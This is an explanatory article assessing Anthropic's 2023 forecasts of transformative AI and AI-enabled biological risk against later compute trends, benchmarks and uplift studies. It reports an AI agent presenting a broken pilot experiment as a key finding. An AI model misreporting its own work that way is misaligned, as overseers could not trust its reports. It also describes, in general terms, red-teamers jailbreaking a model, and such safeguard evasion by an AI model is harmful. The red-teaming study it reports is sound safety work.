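# Anthropic's 2023 claims about rapid AI progress and near-term risk

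## What Anthropic claimed in March and July 2023

Anthropic is an American company that develops large language models, the kind of artificial intelligence (AI) behind chatbots. Dario Amodei started it in 2021 with his sister Daniela and other former employees of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, according to Fortune (2023). In 2023 the company made two public forecasts about how fast AI would advance and how soon it could become dangerous. *Core views on AI safety* (2023), an essay Anthropic published on 8 March, argued that AI might begin to change the world as much as the industrial revolution did, perhaps within ten years. On 25 July, Amodei warned a US Senate subcommittee that within two to three years AI might supply the expertise that most people lack for a large-scale biological attack (*Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, 2023).

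On 14 March, six days after the essay, OpenAI released its GPT-4 model and Anthropic released its own chatbot, Claude (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI debuts GPT-4 as rival Anthropic rolls out new Claude chatbot*, 2023). GPT-4 scored around the top tenth of test takers on a simulated bar exam, up from around the bottom tenth for its predecessor, though OpenAI warned that it still invented facts and made reasoning errors. Anthropic had trained the first Claude in the spring of 2022 and kept it for research. Anthropic said it began releasing Claude once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. By the time of the hearing, the company had launched Claude 2 and joined six other AI firms in making voluntary safety commitments to the White House.

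### The essay: transformative AI, perhaps within a decade

Anthropic opened the essay with a hedged claim that AI's effects "might be comparable" to those of the industrial and scientific revolutions, and that effects on this scale "could start to arrive soon – perhaps in the coming decade". The essay uses the term "transformative AI" for systems with effects this large. Under this claim, the effects could begin by March 2033 without being complete by then. Anthropic was slightly firmer in the essay's bullet-point summary, where it wrote that AI "will have a very large impact" and left only the date open.

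Anthropic gave its one number in a footnote. It combined the expected growth in training compute (the total amount of calculation used to train a model) with scaling laws, the measured, predictable improvements in models as compute, data and model size grow. It concluded that the facts "jointly support a greater than 10% likelihood" of broadly human-level AI within the next decade. This is a lower bound, so it is consistent with estimates of both 15% and 70%. It also concerns a different event from the one in the opening paragraph, because a model could match people at most tasks for years before offices and laboratories reorganised around it. Anthropic admitted that the step from more compute to more ability rested on intuition, and that most of the disagreement inside the company was about that step.

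Elsewhere in the essay, Anthropic called its overall view of rapid progress "more likely than not". In that view, AI keeps improving without stalling, AI speeds up AI research, and most or all knowledge work may become automatable "in the not-too-distant future". Anthropic gave no dates for these developments, so the phrase is consistent with the footnote, which gave a dated milestone a better than one-in-ten chance. Quoting the essay as calling transformative AI by 2033 more likely than not wrongly combines the two statements. Anthropic also allowed that its view might be "completely wrongheaded" and that its own work on AI might have biased it.

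Anthropic wrote that it did "not believe that the systems available today pose an imminent concern". In December 2023, after the July testimony, its chief science officer repeated that sentence to senators, along with the phrase "perhaps in the coming decade", in *Written Statement for AI Insight Forum* (Kaplan, 2023).

Anthropic named two sources of danger. People might build systems more capable than themselves whose goals conflict with human interests, and fail to notice, much as a chess novice cannot spot a grandmaster's bad moves. Rapid progress might also disrupt employment and the balance of power between nations so badly that developers racing one another stop being careful. The company did not claim to know how hard making AI safe would be, and described three scenarios. In the optimistic one, existing training methods are already largely sufficient. In the intermediate one, catastrophe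 is possible but a large scientific effort can prevent it. In the pessimistic one, nobody can control a system broadly more capable than humans, so nobody should build one. Anthropic proposed to act as though the pessimistic scenario might be true until it had good evidence otherwise.

Deliberate misuse gets little space in this scheme, appearing mainly as a problem that would remain in the optimistic scenario. In *Anthropic*, a page of critical notes on the essay that he last updated that April, Andy Matuschak complained that the two-part model seemed to ignore "bad people doing bad things", which worried him more at the time than alignment failures did. By July, misuse was Amodei's main subject.

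### The testimony: one forecast in several wordings

Amodei sorted the risks of AI by when he expected them. Short-term risks, such as bias, privacy violations and misinformation, already existed. Medium-term risks were two to three years away and would come from systems good enough at science and engineering that people could misuse them to cause large-scale destruction. Long-term risks would come from autonomous systems that people might be unable to control and that could, at the extreme, threaten humanity. He asked the senators to concentrate on medium-term risks, especially those involving biology, though he also named cybersecurity, chemistry and nuclear technology.

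Amodei's evidence was a six-month red-teaming study, in which experts try to get dangerous output from a model. Anthropic said it spent more than 150 hours on this with biosecurity specialists. Amodei said that some steps in making a biological weapon require knowledge that is not on Google or in textbooks. He said the models of 2023 could fill in some of those steps, "but incompletely and unreliably", and called this the first, nascent signs of risk.

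He drew different forecasts from that finding on different occasions. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024) contains both his written text and a transcript of what he said aloud. He discussed the subject again in an interview that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published on 8 August 2023.

| Occasion | Forecast about biology | Condition attached |
|---|---|---|
| Written testimony | "Substantial risk" that in 2–3 years AI can "fill in all the missing pieces", which "could greatly widen the range of actors with the technical capability" for an attack | "if appropriate guardrails and mitigations are not put in place" |
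| Spoken opening statement | The same "substantial risk", "enabling many more actors to carry out large-scale biological attacks" | None |
| Answer to the chair, Senator Richard Blumenthal | Biological risks "likely to come in 2 to 3 years" | None |
| Late answer to Senator Josh Hawley | Biological risks in "2025, 2026, maybe even some chance of 2024" | Unless restraints on AI systems exist by then |
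| Podcast interview | "It could be 50-50" | None |

The "guardrails and mitigations" in the written testimony are safeguards, meaning the training, filters and monitoring meant to stop a model from helping with harmful tasks. The most obvious change in the spoken opening statement is that it leaves them out, which turns a warning about what happens if nobody acts into something closer to a prediction. A less obvious change matters about as much: AI that *could* widen the range of people with the *technical capability* for an attack became AI that *would* enable many more people to *carry out* attacks. Most listeners heard this stronger version, but there is no need to assume the changes were deliberate, since Amodei was cutting a six-page document to a few minutes and the condition about safeguards came up again near the end of the hearing.

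"Likely" is stronger still, since a one-in-five risk can be substantial without being likely. But Amodei used the word in passing while describing his testimony, so it is weak evidence of what he believed. His podcast remark that it could be 50-50 is a better guide, though he wavered there too. Minutes earlier, he had told Patel that the trend "shows every sign" of a real problem in two or three years.

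The forecast window, two to three years from the hearing, runs from July 2025 to July 2026. The careful written wording of the forecast makes it hard to test. If developers installed safeguards and no attack followed, the forecast would be neither confirmed nor refuted, and even a substantial risk might not materialise. But it is possible to check whether models released by the end of the window could have filled in the missing pieces with their safeguards off or broken.

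Amodei also described autonomous AI as nearer than the March essay had. He told Blumenthal that truly autonomous models were more than two to three years off "but might not be a whole lot more than that". He told Patel that a model that passes for a generally well-educated person over an hour's conversation could arrive in two or three years, but that this might not be when AI changes how the economy works.

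Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, one of the pioneers of neural networks, testified beside him and gave a much wider range. He told the subcommittee that human-level AI could be "within a few years or decades", and that the short end, say five years, worried him. When Blumenthal later summed up the panel as agreeing that superhuman AI was perhaps a couple of years away, Bengio replied that it could be a few years or a couple of decades, because research is impossible to predict. He did not give his own date for the biological risk.

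### How the press reported it

The forecast was already being simplified before Amodei spoke. Blumenthal said in his opening remarks that several witnesses had "put the timeline at 2 years" for the most severe biological dangers, and that it might be shorter. Reporters then worked mostly from Amodei's spoken statement, and most left out the condition about safeguards. Fox News quoted the spoken forecast accurately and in full, but that version did not include the condition. Bartz's Reuters article, *US senators express bipartisan alarm about AI, focusing on biological attack*, reported that AI could help "otherwise unskilled" people develop biological weapons, and included Amodei's point that AI could not yet do this. Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Amodei Warns US Senators of AI-Powered Weapons* (2023) opened by describing AI as "much closer than anticipated" to overtaking human intelligence and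 helping to produce weapons of mass destruction.

The Washington Times (2023) gave the strongest version of the claim. Its first sentence said Anthropic was warning that new AI tools "will fuel the proliferation of bioweapons", although the phrase "substantial risk" appears further down the article. The Washington Post's account, which survives in IBJ's reprint, *AI leaders warn Congress the technology could be used to create bioweapons*, shortened the forecast to "as little as two years". But it came closest to keeping the condition, because it quoted Amodei's closing remark that without restraints on AI systems "we're going to have a bad time".

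### What "fill in all the missing pieces" could mean

Much of the later argument over whether Amodei was right comes from people reading this phrase differently. It can have at least three meanings, and the evidence for each looks quite different.

On the *knowledge reading*, a model can correctly answer questions about every hard step. Researchers can test this without human subjects by putting questions to the model and having specialists mark the answers. Anthropic's study began this way. Rocco Casagrande, whose team the company approached to do the red teaming, described a rubric of several dozen questions that probed gaps in critical knowledge along the whole technical pathway. So the finding Amodei presented to the Senate was mainly about whether models could answer such questions correctly.

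On the *uplift reading*, a model helps people with little experience do the work better. Uplift means how much better people do at a task with an AI model than with the internet alone, and Anthropic has since used the word for such comparisons between novices. Knowledge in a model does not guarantee uplift. A novice may not know what to ask or may not recognise a wrong answer, or the hard part may be tacit knowledge, which is practical skill that is difficult to put in writing. Amodei's explanation to Patel leans this way. He said the missing pieces were often implicit knowledge, such as how to work out what had gone wrong in a failed laboratory procedure. He also said that people had misunderstood the testimony, and that he was not particularly worried about a model reciting alarming facts anyone could look up.

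The *attack reading* is that more people could actually carry out a large-scale attack. The spoken statement described this, and most newspapers reported it, but it requires a good deal more than the other two readings. Amodei called specialised knowledge "one of the things that currently keeps us safe", which implies that there are others. An attacker also needs materials, equipment and time, and has to want to attack and avoid detection. A model could therefore fully satisfy the knowledge reading while barely increasing the number of people capable of an attack. But modest help with one bottleneck might matter a lot to someone who already had everything else.

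Anthropic's 2023 evidence supported a cautious version of the claim, read as a claim about knowledge, and an extrapolation from that version. It did not show that the extrapolation would hold for real attacks. The written testimony's use of "could" and "technical capability" suggests that Amodei knew this.

### What Amodei asked Congress to do

He made three requests. First, the United States should secure the AI supply chain, from chipmaking machines to the trained models on company servers, which thieves could copy. Second, Congress should require developers to test new and more powerful models during training and before release, with outside parties and government security experts taking part, and should allow the release only of models that pass. Third, Congress should fund research on how to measure AI systems, through the National Institute of Standards and Technology and a proposed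 national pool of computing resources for researchers, because nobody yet knew how to find everything a model could do wrong without first releasing it widely.

The requests follow fairly directly from the condition in the written forecast. Anthropic's own safeguards would not help if somebody stole a model, built one from scratch or adapted a powerful one that another developer had made freely downloadable. Amodei told the senators that a company can monitor how people use a model and cut off a user if it runs the model itself, but not if it has released the model in an uncontrolled way. He thought the open models released up to then posed relatively limited risks, but he worried about the direction in which things were heading. He had no preference between a new agency and an existing one for running the tests, as long as it happened fast.

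Amodei's written testimony also contains an admission that he left out of his spoken opening. Because AI systems are so hard to control, he wrote, there was "a real possibility" that rigorous standards would cause "a substantial slowdown in AI development", and this "may be a necessary outcome". He hoped that companies would instead compete to be the first able to deploy safely. Anthropic has kept asking for something similar, and in June 2026 it again called on Congress to require independent testing (Quartz, 2026).

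### The objection from commercial interest

Critics immediately pointed out that Anthropic sells the technology it warns about. The Washington Post's report of the hearing mentioned sceptics who argued that hype about AI's power helps companies sell it. Hawley pressed Amodei about Google, which had reportedly invested $300 million in Anthropic for a stake of at least 10 percent. Amodei said that sounded broadly correct, that Google controlled no board seats, and that the relationship was mainly about hardware. Hawley, unconvinced, argued that what counts as ethical AI will depend on who controls it, and asked whether Claude might one day become part of Google's search engine. Amodei said only that this was not happening at present.

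In the spring, Matuschak had complained more generally that *Core Views* did not discuss the incentives of Anthropic's founders, funders and staff, all of whom would face "enormous net incentives to accelerate". If the company meant to resist that pressure, he wrote, it needed to justify the claim at length. He also asked why the public should trust Anthropic, and why people should not press for a complete halt to its work.

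At the start of his written testimony, Amodei gave three reasons to build AI despite its severe risks. First, the benefits, in areas such as medicine and energy, would be profound if people could manage the risks. Second, if the United States gave the technology up, its adversaries would have it instead. Third, the best protections against powerful AI often require powerful AI, so a safety-minded company has to work at the frontier. Only the third is a reason for Anthropic to exist, since other American companies could supply the benefits and the national lead. The March essay made the same argument, but conceded that safety research on the largest models might speed up the technology the company feared. Amodei told Patel that the downside of Anthropic's part in the race was "not zero", but that others had set off the acceleration of late 2022 and early 2023.

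None of this fully addresses Matuschak's point about what would restrain the company once it had a financial incentive to move forward. *Core Views* comes closest when it promises that Anthropic will publicly commit to developing models beyond a certain level of capability only if they can meet safety standards. Anthropic published those commitments in September 2023 as its Responsible Scaling Policy, which links a model's dangerous abilities to required safeguards. Kaplan told senators that the policy implicitly required the company to pause training if its models advanced faster than its safety procedures, but Anthropic wrote the policy itself and could change it.

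Anthropic's commercial interest is a good reason to look for evidence from outside the company, but it is weak evidence that the forecasts were wrong. A company that cared only about selling chatbots had little to gain from telling Congress that its product might help someone start an epidemic, or from asking for tests that could delay its next release. However, strict rules can also benefit a company that expects to meet them more easily than its rivals.

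## Evidence from trends: the forecast of transformative AI within a decade

Anthropic published enough of its reasoning about the decade to March 2033 for an outsider to redo the calculations. That reasoning starts from scaling laws. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a vast body of text. The loss measures how poorly it predicts, so lower is better. As *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains, the loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one half has a loss of about 0.69, compared with about 1.39 for a probability of one quarter.

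Jared Kaplan, later Anthropic's chief science officer, and his colleagues reported in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) that loss falls as a power of training compute, with an exponent of about 0.05, as long as data and model size grow too. Each tenfold increase in compute then cuts the loss by about 11%. The pattern is regular enough that a developer can train small models and predict the loss of a much larger one, but not which tasks the larger model will be able to do.

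### Rebuilding the 2023 forecast

In a footnote to *Core Views*, Anthropic estimated that GPT-3 (2020) used about 250 times the training compute of GPT-2 (2019), and that the best models of 2023 used about 50 times as much as GPT-3. It expected training compute to grow roughly another 1,000x over the next five years.

A 1,000x increase in training compute over five years is about 4x a year. Scaling laws work in multiples, so it is natural to compare jumps on a logarithmic scale. On that scale, a 1,000x increase is log 1,000 ÷ log 250, or 1.25, times the size of the 250x jump from GPT-2 to GPT-3. Anthropic called the coming jump "significantly larger" than the earlier one, which somewhat overstates a 25% difference.

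In other respects the estimate was cautious. Anthropic reported in the same essay that compute for the largest models had been growing 10x a year, which would have given 100,000x over five years. The footnote also left out better algorithms, although Anthropic wrote elsewhere in the essay that their effect has to be multiplied in. The calculation also stops in 2028, halfway through the decade covered by the forecast of a greater than 10% chance.

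In his Senate testimony, Amodei used a different formula. He measured the "power or intelligence" of an AI system roughly by multiplying the number of chips used in training (growing 2x to 5x a year), their speed (2x every one to two years, or 1.4x to 2x a year) and the effectiveness of the algorithms (about 2x a year). Together, these rates imply growth of about 5.7x to 20x a year.

| Extrapolation | Growth per year | Total | GPT-2-to-GPT-3 jumps |
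|---|---|---|---|
| *Core Views*, past rate continued | 10x | 100,000x in five years | 2.1 |
| *Core Views*, actual forecast | 4x | 1,000x in five years | 1.25 |
| Testimony, low end | 5.7x | 32x in two years | 0.6 |
| Testimony, high end | 20x | 8,000x in three years | 1.6 |

The testimony's two totals differ by a factor of 250, which is as large as the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-3. A senator could have inferred from these totals that models would improve a good deal, but not whether they would improve enough to "fill in all the missing pieces" of a biological attack.

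A bigger problem with calling the product "intelligence" is that it measures what goes into a model. If the exponent is 0.05 and better algorithms count as extra compute, a 32-fold increase cuts the loss by 16% and an 8,000-fold increase cuts it by 36%. Neither percentage corresponds to any known level of skill, in biology or anything else. To get from lower loss to skill, Anthropic relied on an intuition it admitted to in *Core Views*. Its staff had seen the earlier jumps up close, and they wrote that it "feels to many of us" as though a larger one could bring human-level performance on most tasks.

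### Whether the inputs grew as forecast

The trends held fairly closely. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates in *Trends in AI* (2026) that training compute for leading language models has grown 5x a year since 2020, with a 90% range of 4x to 6x.

Individual models provide a rougher check. OpenAI put GPT-3's training at about 3 × 10²³ operations, so Anthropic's figure of 50 times that amount implies about 1.6 × 10²⁵ for the best models of early 2023. The largest run in Epoch AI's records, for Grok 4 in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶. That is about 30 times more in a little over two years, or slightly over 4x a year. Anthropic was also right not to extend the 10x trend, since Epoch AI finds growth of 4.4x a year over the whole period since 2010 and across a broader set of models.

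Amodei's ranges for chips and chip speed multiply to between 2.8x and 10x a year, so 5x fits well within the combined range. But his formula omitted the growth in training time, which Epoch AI put at about 1.4x a year and found accounted for roughly a third of the scaling since 2018. Most of the rest came from higher spending, with the cost of a leading training run rising 3.5x a year.

Algorithmic progress is harder to measure. Researchers from Epoch AI and elsewhere estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that the compute needed to reach a given performance had halved about every eight months, a gain of 2.8x a year. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained models on different combinations of publicly known training recipes and text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data reduced the compute needed by a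 factor of 12.0, and better recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. If these gains multiply, the total is 44x in six years, or 1.9x a year. Amodei's figure of 2x therefore looks reasonable, and perhaps a little low. However, Patel and Han's models were tiny, using about one thirty-thousandth of GPT-3's compute, and their experiment did not cover training after pretraining.

### Progress came by a different route

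That omission matters because, for almost three years, most of OpenAI's visible progress came after pretraining. On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the company's pretraining losses back to GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the losses differ little between GPT-4, from March 2023, and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Over that period OpenAI relied mainly on reinforcement learning, in which a model tries problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers, and on "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before replying. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

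Anthropic's conclusion held up better than its argument. AI models kept getting more capable, but for much of the time, at least at OpenAI, the scaling law in the 2023 essay did not drive the improvement. This can be read in Anthropic's favour, since developers found another way to improve models when one slowed down. It also means that the accuracy of the compute forecast does not prove that the company's reasoning from compute to capability was sound.

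Progress in pretraining has since sped up. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the AI evaluation group METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's loss figures for 13 models. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times faster. The typical probability a model gave to the right token therefore rose by about 2% a year before the change and about 17% a year after it.

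In *gw's Shortform*, the pseudonymous LessWrong user gw (2026) offers a more mundane explanation than a general acceleration, which is that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then two years of delayed research arrived at once. This fits the timing, and METR's steep line covers less than a year at one company, so extending it to 2033 would be rash. The philosopher Toby Ord has also raised the possibility of a measurement artefact, which Mowshowitz doubts. On gw's account, the improvement is real but may not continue at that speed.

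Broader measures of capability sped up earlier. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a capabilities index, and the best score has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Epoch AI also found an acceleration in three of the four capability measures it examined. The exception was a coding test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, a setting that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on.

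*Core Views* also predicted that AI would speed up AI research. METR examined this at Anthropic in November 2026. According to a summary by Globaia, METR thinks Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, and guesses that about 80% of the speedup comes from AI helping the researchers. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, takes this as strong evidence that AI will automate AI research sooner than he had expected.

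The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, is not convinced that help from AI explains the faster pace of Anthropic's models. OpenAI's models had a similar one-off doubling of pace in 2024, when AI agents were too weak to have caused it, so Anthropic's may be the same gain from reinforcement learning arriving a year later. The cause matters for the decade forecast because help from AI could compound with each new model, unlike a one-off gain.

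### What models could do by late 2026

The Remote Labor Index is probably the most useful single measure here because it consists of real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human evaluators compare the AI's work with a paid professional's, and the score is the share of projects on which the AI did at least as well. The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. By mid-2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported a score of 41.3% for Fable 5.2, about twice that of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

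Part of the rise to 15.8% came from a better set-up. The Center for AI Safety gave agents up to 24 hours per project, professional software and a second agent to criticise drafts. But no plausible change in set-up accounts for the whole sixteenfold rise in thirteen months.

Progress in mathematics has been more dramatic. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, 2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, and that about 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (LessWrong, 2026) counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. These results show that language models can do original intellectual work, which some people doubted in 2023.

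Epoch AI gave six leading models ordinary office research tasks from its own work and judged the results as it would judge an employee's. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that no model met that standard on any task. Fable 5.2 came closest, with an average of 82%.

The failures can be surprisingly basic. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier round in which GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment with a text limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented this as a key finding about the models it was testing. Yet OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports that the same model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. The phrase "broadly human-level" in Anthropic's footnote does not describe a system this uneven, even though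 the system far exceeds most people at some of the hardest things they do.

### Could the trends stop?

Any of these trends could slow or stop, and two of them probably will. Epoch AI argues that training runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense, and that developers will reach that limit around 2027. The supply of chips is a harder constraint. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing at 2.5x a year, down from about 6x in 2023. Anthropic and OpenAI have outpaced this by taking a growing share of the total. Epoch AI expects their growth to fall towards that of the whole supply once their share is large, unless the industry's capital spending, already approaching $1 trillion a year, rises much further.

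The slowdown may come too late to affect Anthropic's five-year calculation. If the largest runs have kept growing at 5x a year since Grok 4, they now use about 300 times the compute of early 2023. If growth fell to 2.5x a year today, they would still use close to 1,000 times as much in March 2028. The slowdown is more likely to affect the forecast for the second half of the decade, which depends increasingly on better algorithms and on AI's contribution to research.

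### Do benchmarks overstate what AI is good for?

Automatic tests often overstate what AI models can do. METR reported in March 2026 that the people who maintain software projects would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the automatic tests of SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark. When the Center for AI Safety tried replacing its human evaluators with an AI judge, the judge gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9%, while the humans had given it 6.3%. The judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so automatic tests may be useful for comparing models but unreliable for measuring how much progress remains.

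Time horizons have a related weakness. A model's time horizon, as METR measures it, is the length of task it can complete reliably, counted in the time a person would need. *METR Time Horizons*, an early 2026 post, put the growth at about 10x a year for recent models, up from 3.3x. But the Center for AI Safety found that models did no worse on freelance projects that had taken people longer. A longer time horizon in software is therefore weak evidence of when AI will be able to transcribe music or test a video game.

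This objection is strong against inferring human-level ability from a benchmark chart, but much weaker against the Remote Labor Index or the mathematical proofs, where AI is judged on the work itself.

### Ability and social impact

Anthropic defined transformative AI by its effects on society, and so far these are small. The economist Jason Furman estimated in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026) that building data centres has raised US GDP by about 0.3%, or about 0.6% if the accompanying stock market boom is included. Most of that comes from spending on AI rather than using it. Furman called the signs of productivity gains "debatable and not large".

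Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, gave the best-known argument for expecting slow adoption in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish inventing AI methods from building useful products and from getting those products adopted, and argue that adoption is limited by how fast people and institutions can change. Factories took decades to gain much from electricity because owners had to redesign buildings and reorganise work around it. Narayanan and Kapoor consider electricity a "normal" technology too, and they do not think AI's effects will be minor. They disagree with forecasts like Anthropic's mostly about how soon those effects will come.

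The main question is whether sufficiently capable AI would need all that reorganisation. A system that could do a whole job from a computer might join a company much as a new remote employee does. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that people would still have to specify, check and supervise the work, and for now they are right. Hong and colleagues stress that a task is still failed if the output meets 65% of the requirements, because someone has to find and fix the rest.

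The same observation is also a reason to expect the effects to arrive unevenly. Improvement saves little labour until AI can do a task to an acceptable standard, and then people hand the task over. Epoch AI dropped basic chart-making from its test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt, and the group now partly automates that step. If many tasks are close to the standard, today's GDP figures are a poor guide to those of 2030. Mathematics fits both views. A computer can check a proof, so a new result doesn't need customers, regulators or redesigned factories before it counts.

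### What a "greater than 10%" forecast risks

If broadly human-level AI has not arrived by March 2033, someone who put the chance at exactly 10% will have given that outcome a 90% probability, and a sceptic who put the chance at 1% will have given it 99%. The result would therefore favour the sceptic by only 1.1 to 1. If human-level AI has arrived, the result would favour the 10% forecast by 10 to 1. Anthropic had little to lose from the number, which is reasonable because Anthropic meant it to persuade people to prepare for something they might otherwise dismiss. The number still suits that purpose, since few people who have followed the past year would now put the chance below 10%.

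In January 2026, Amodei made a much riskier forecast in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He saw a "decent chance" of "powerful AI" within one to two years and a "very strong chance" within the next few, though he wrote that it might also be considerably further off. He meant a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, able to work alone for days or weeks on anything a person can do from a computer, and running in millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. That is well above the "broadly human-level" AI of the 2023 footnote.

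Amodei gave the same reasons as *Core Views*, which were AI's long record of smooth improvement and its growing part in building its successors, and he added that the improvement might not continue. He exaggerated the starting point when he wrote that three years earlier AI had been "barely capable of writing a single line of code". In March 2023, Anthropic was already citing code models that made AI researchers more productive.

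The early end of Amodei's range is January 2027. The models of late 2026 meet parts of his definition, such as proving unsolved theorems. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that the Wharton professor Ethan Mollick calls Fable 5.2 "jagged AGI". AGI (artificial general intelligence) usually means AI that matches people across most intellectual work. But a system that outperformed Nobel laureates in most fields would not fail every task in a small research group's ordinary work. If models still fail all such tasks in January 2028, Amodei's one-to-two-year forecast will have been wrong, and only his forecast of the "next few" years could still be right.

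## Evidence from experiments: whether AI helps novices with biological weapons work

Amodei based his forecast on expert red teaming, which can show what information a model can provide but not what an untrained person could do with it. Researchers have since compared people who had AI with people who had only the internet, first on writing plans and answering hard questions, and later on laboratory work. AI helped a great deal with the plans and questions, but much less, and possibly not at all, in the laboratory.

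### The 2023 red teaming

Anthropic described the work in a post published the day after the hearing. The experts used a version of its model without the monitoring that covered the public one, and they learned to jailbreak it, or get around its training to refuse dangerous requests. The model sometimes gave accurate, detailed answers at an expert level. Such answers were infrequent in most, but not all, of the areas they studied, and larger models did better. Anthropic concluded that a model without safeguards could help a malicious user work faster than with the internet alone, and do some tasks they otherwise couldn't. It called both effects "likely small today, but growing relatively fast".

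Outsiders could check almost none of this. Anthropic considered the details too sensitive to publish, so it withheld the questions, the scores and the areas where the model did well, and briefed governments and other developers instead. That is defensible, because a list of the dangerous questions a model answers well would help an attacker. But Anthropic seems to have relied on judgement when it compared the model with the internet, since in the same post it listed measuring a model's speedup over a search engine among the experiments it would like to run. The testers were also specialists rather than novices.

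In *Propaganda or Science*, the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn (2023) checked the biological evidence cited in a policy paper on open models and judged Anthropic's statements the best of it. 1a3orn called them "more than zero evidence", but asked what "small" meant and whether the experts had also spent 150 hours searching for the same knowledge online.

In the comments on *Propaganda or Science*, an employee of SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, replied that people in the field often have evidence they think is too dangerous to share, but conceded that someone who misreads secret evidence is still wrong. 1a3orn answered that an organisation asking for laws based on secret information must be "absolutely above reproach" in the reasoning it shares. By that standard, the 2023 study gave good reason to run experiments but was a poor substitute for them.

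### The objection that it was all online already

1a3orn argued that the risk should be taken seriously only if the model provides knowledge people cannot easily get elsewhere and lack of that knowledge is a real obstacle to making a weapon. If materials and production account for 99.9% of the difficulty, even a model that teaches perfectly removes only the other 0.1%.

The best-known test of the first condition came from RAND, an American policy research institute. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) asked twelve teams of three researchers to play malicious groups and gave them seven weeks to plan an attack. Four teams had only the internet, and eight also had one of two language models available in the summer of 2023. Specialists in biology and security scored every plan from 1 to 9. The plans made with AI averaged 3.30 and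 the others 3.52, and none was good enough to act on. If AI made no difference, a gap that large between the averages would still appear by chance about two times in three.

The study was too small to show that the models added nothing. Its figures are consistent with AI having made the plans anywhere from about 1.2 points worse to 0.8 points better. A bigger problem is that the models still had safeguards, and one refused so many questions that its users went back to Google. The study therefore provides little evidence about Amodei's written forecast, which concerned AI without adequate safeguards.

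RAND later added a team skilled at jailbreaking, which produced the highest-scoring plan. But the chat logs and interviews showed that the team learned its biology mainly by diligently reading scientific papers. Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, highlighted RAND's conclusion that a team's composition mattered more than whether it had a model.

Amodei replied to the sceptics in his January 2026 essay. He wrote that Google could never supply everything, because genomes can be found there but certain key steps and a great deal of practical know-how cannot. By the end of 2023, he said, models were "clearly providing information beyond what Google could give" for some steps. He cited no evidence for that date, and Mouton and colleagues had found that the worrying answers from models a few months older generally matched material already online. Both statements can be true,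 since the models RAND tested refused so many requests. But the public evidence for Amodei's claim about 2023 is still mostly Anthropic's own summary.

Later experiments have made this dispute less important because the comparison group can use the internet, so any benefit they find from AI goes beyond what the internet provides.

The second condition is harder to test, because no experiment asks volunteers to acquire dangerous materials or avoid the police. The historical record is ambiguous. RAND counted 36 terrorist attacks with biological agents in 50 years, with a median death toll of zero. The United States alone trains nearly 10,000 PhDs in biological and biomedical sciences a year, according to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, and almost none of them attack anyone. This may mean that lack of skill is not what holds attackers back. Amodei concludes instead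 that people with the skill rarely have the motive, and that AI could give the skill to people who have the motive. The experiments provide evidence on whether AI can transfer the skill, but not on how many people would use it.

### Tests of knowledge and planning

Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (2025) points out that models soon approached perfect scores on most multiple-choice biology tests. Those tests cover textbook facts, which were never the main worry. In spring 2025 SecureBio introduced the Virology Capabilities Test, which tests the ability to work out what has gone wrong in a laboratory procedure and how to fix it. Test-takers must identify every true statement in a list to get a question right, and expert virologists averaged only about 22%. OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of them, although they had internet access and answered questions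 within their own specialities.

The result surprised the people who made the test. Jasper Götting of SecureBio told the publication Transformer that people may call such knowledge "tacit" only because they can't keep all the pieces in mind without years of experience to connect them. A model can connect them without that experience. The result is the strongest evidence for reading Amodei's forecast as a claim about knowledge, and it came before the period the forecast covered. But the test covers troubleshooting, not every step of making a weapon.

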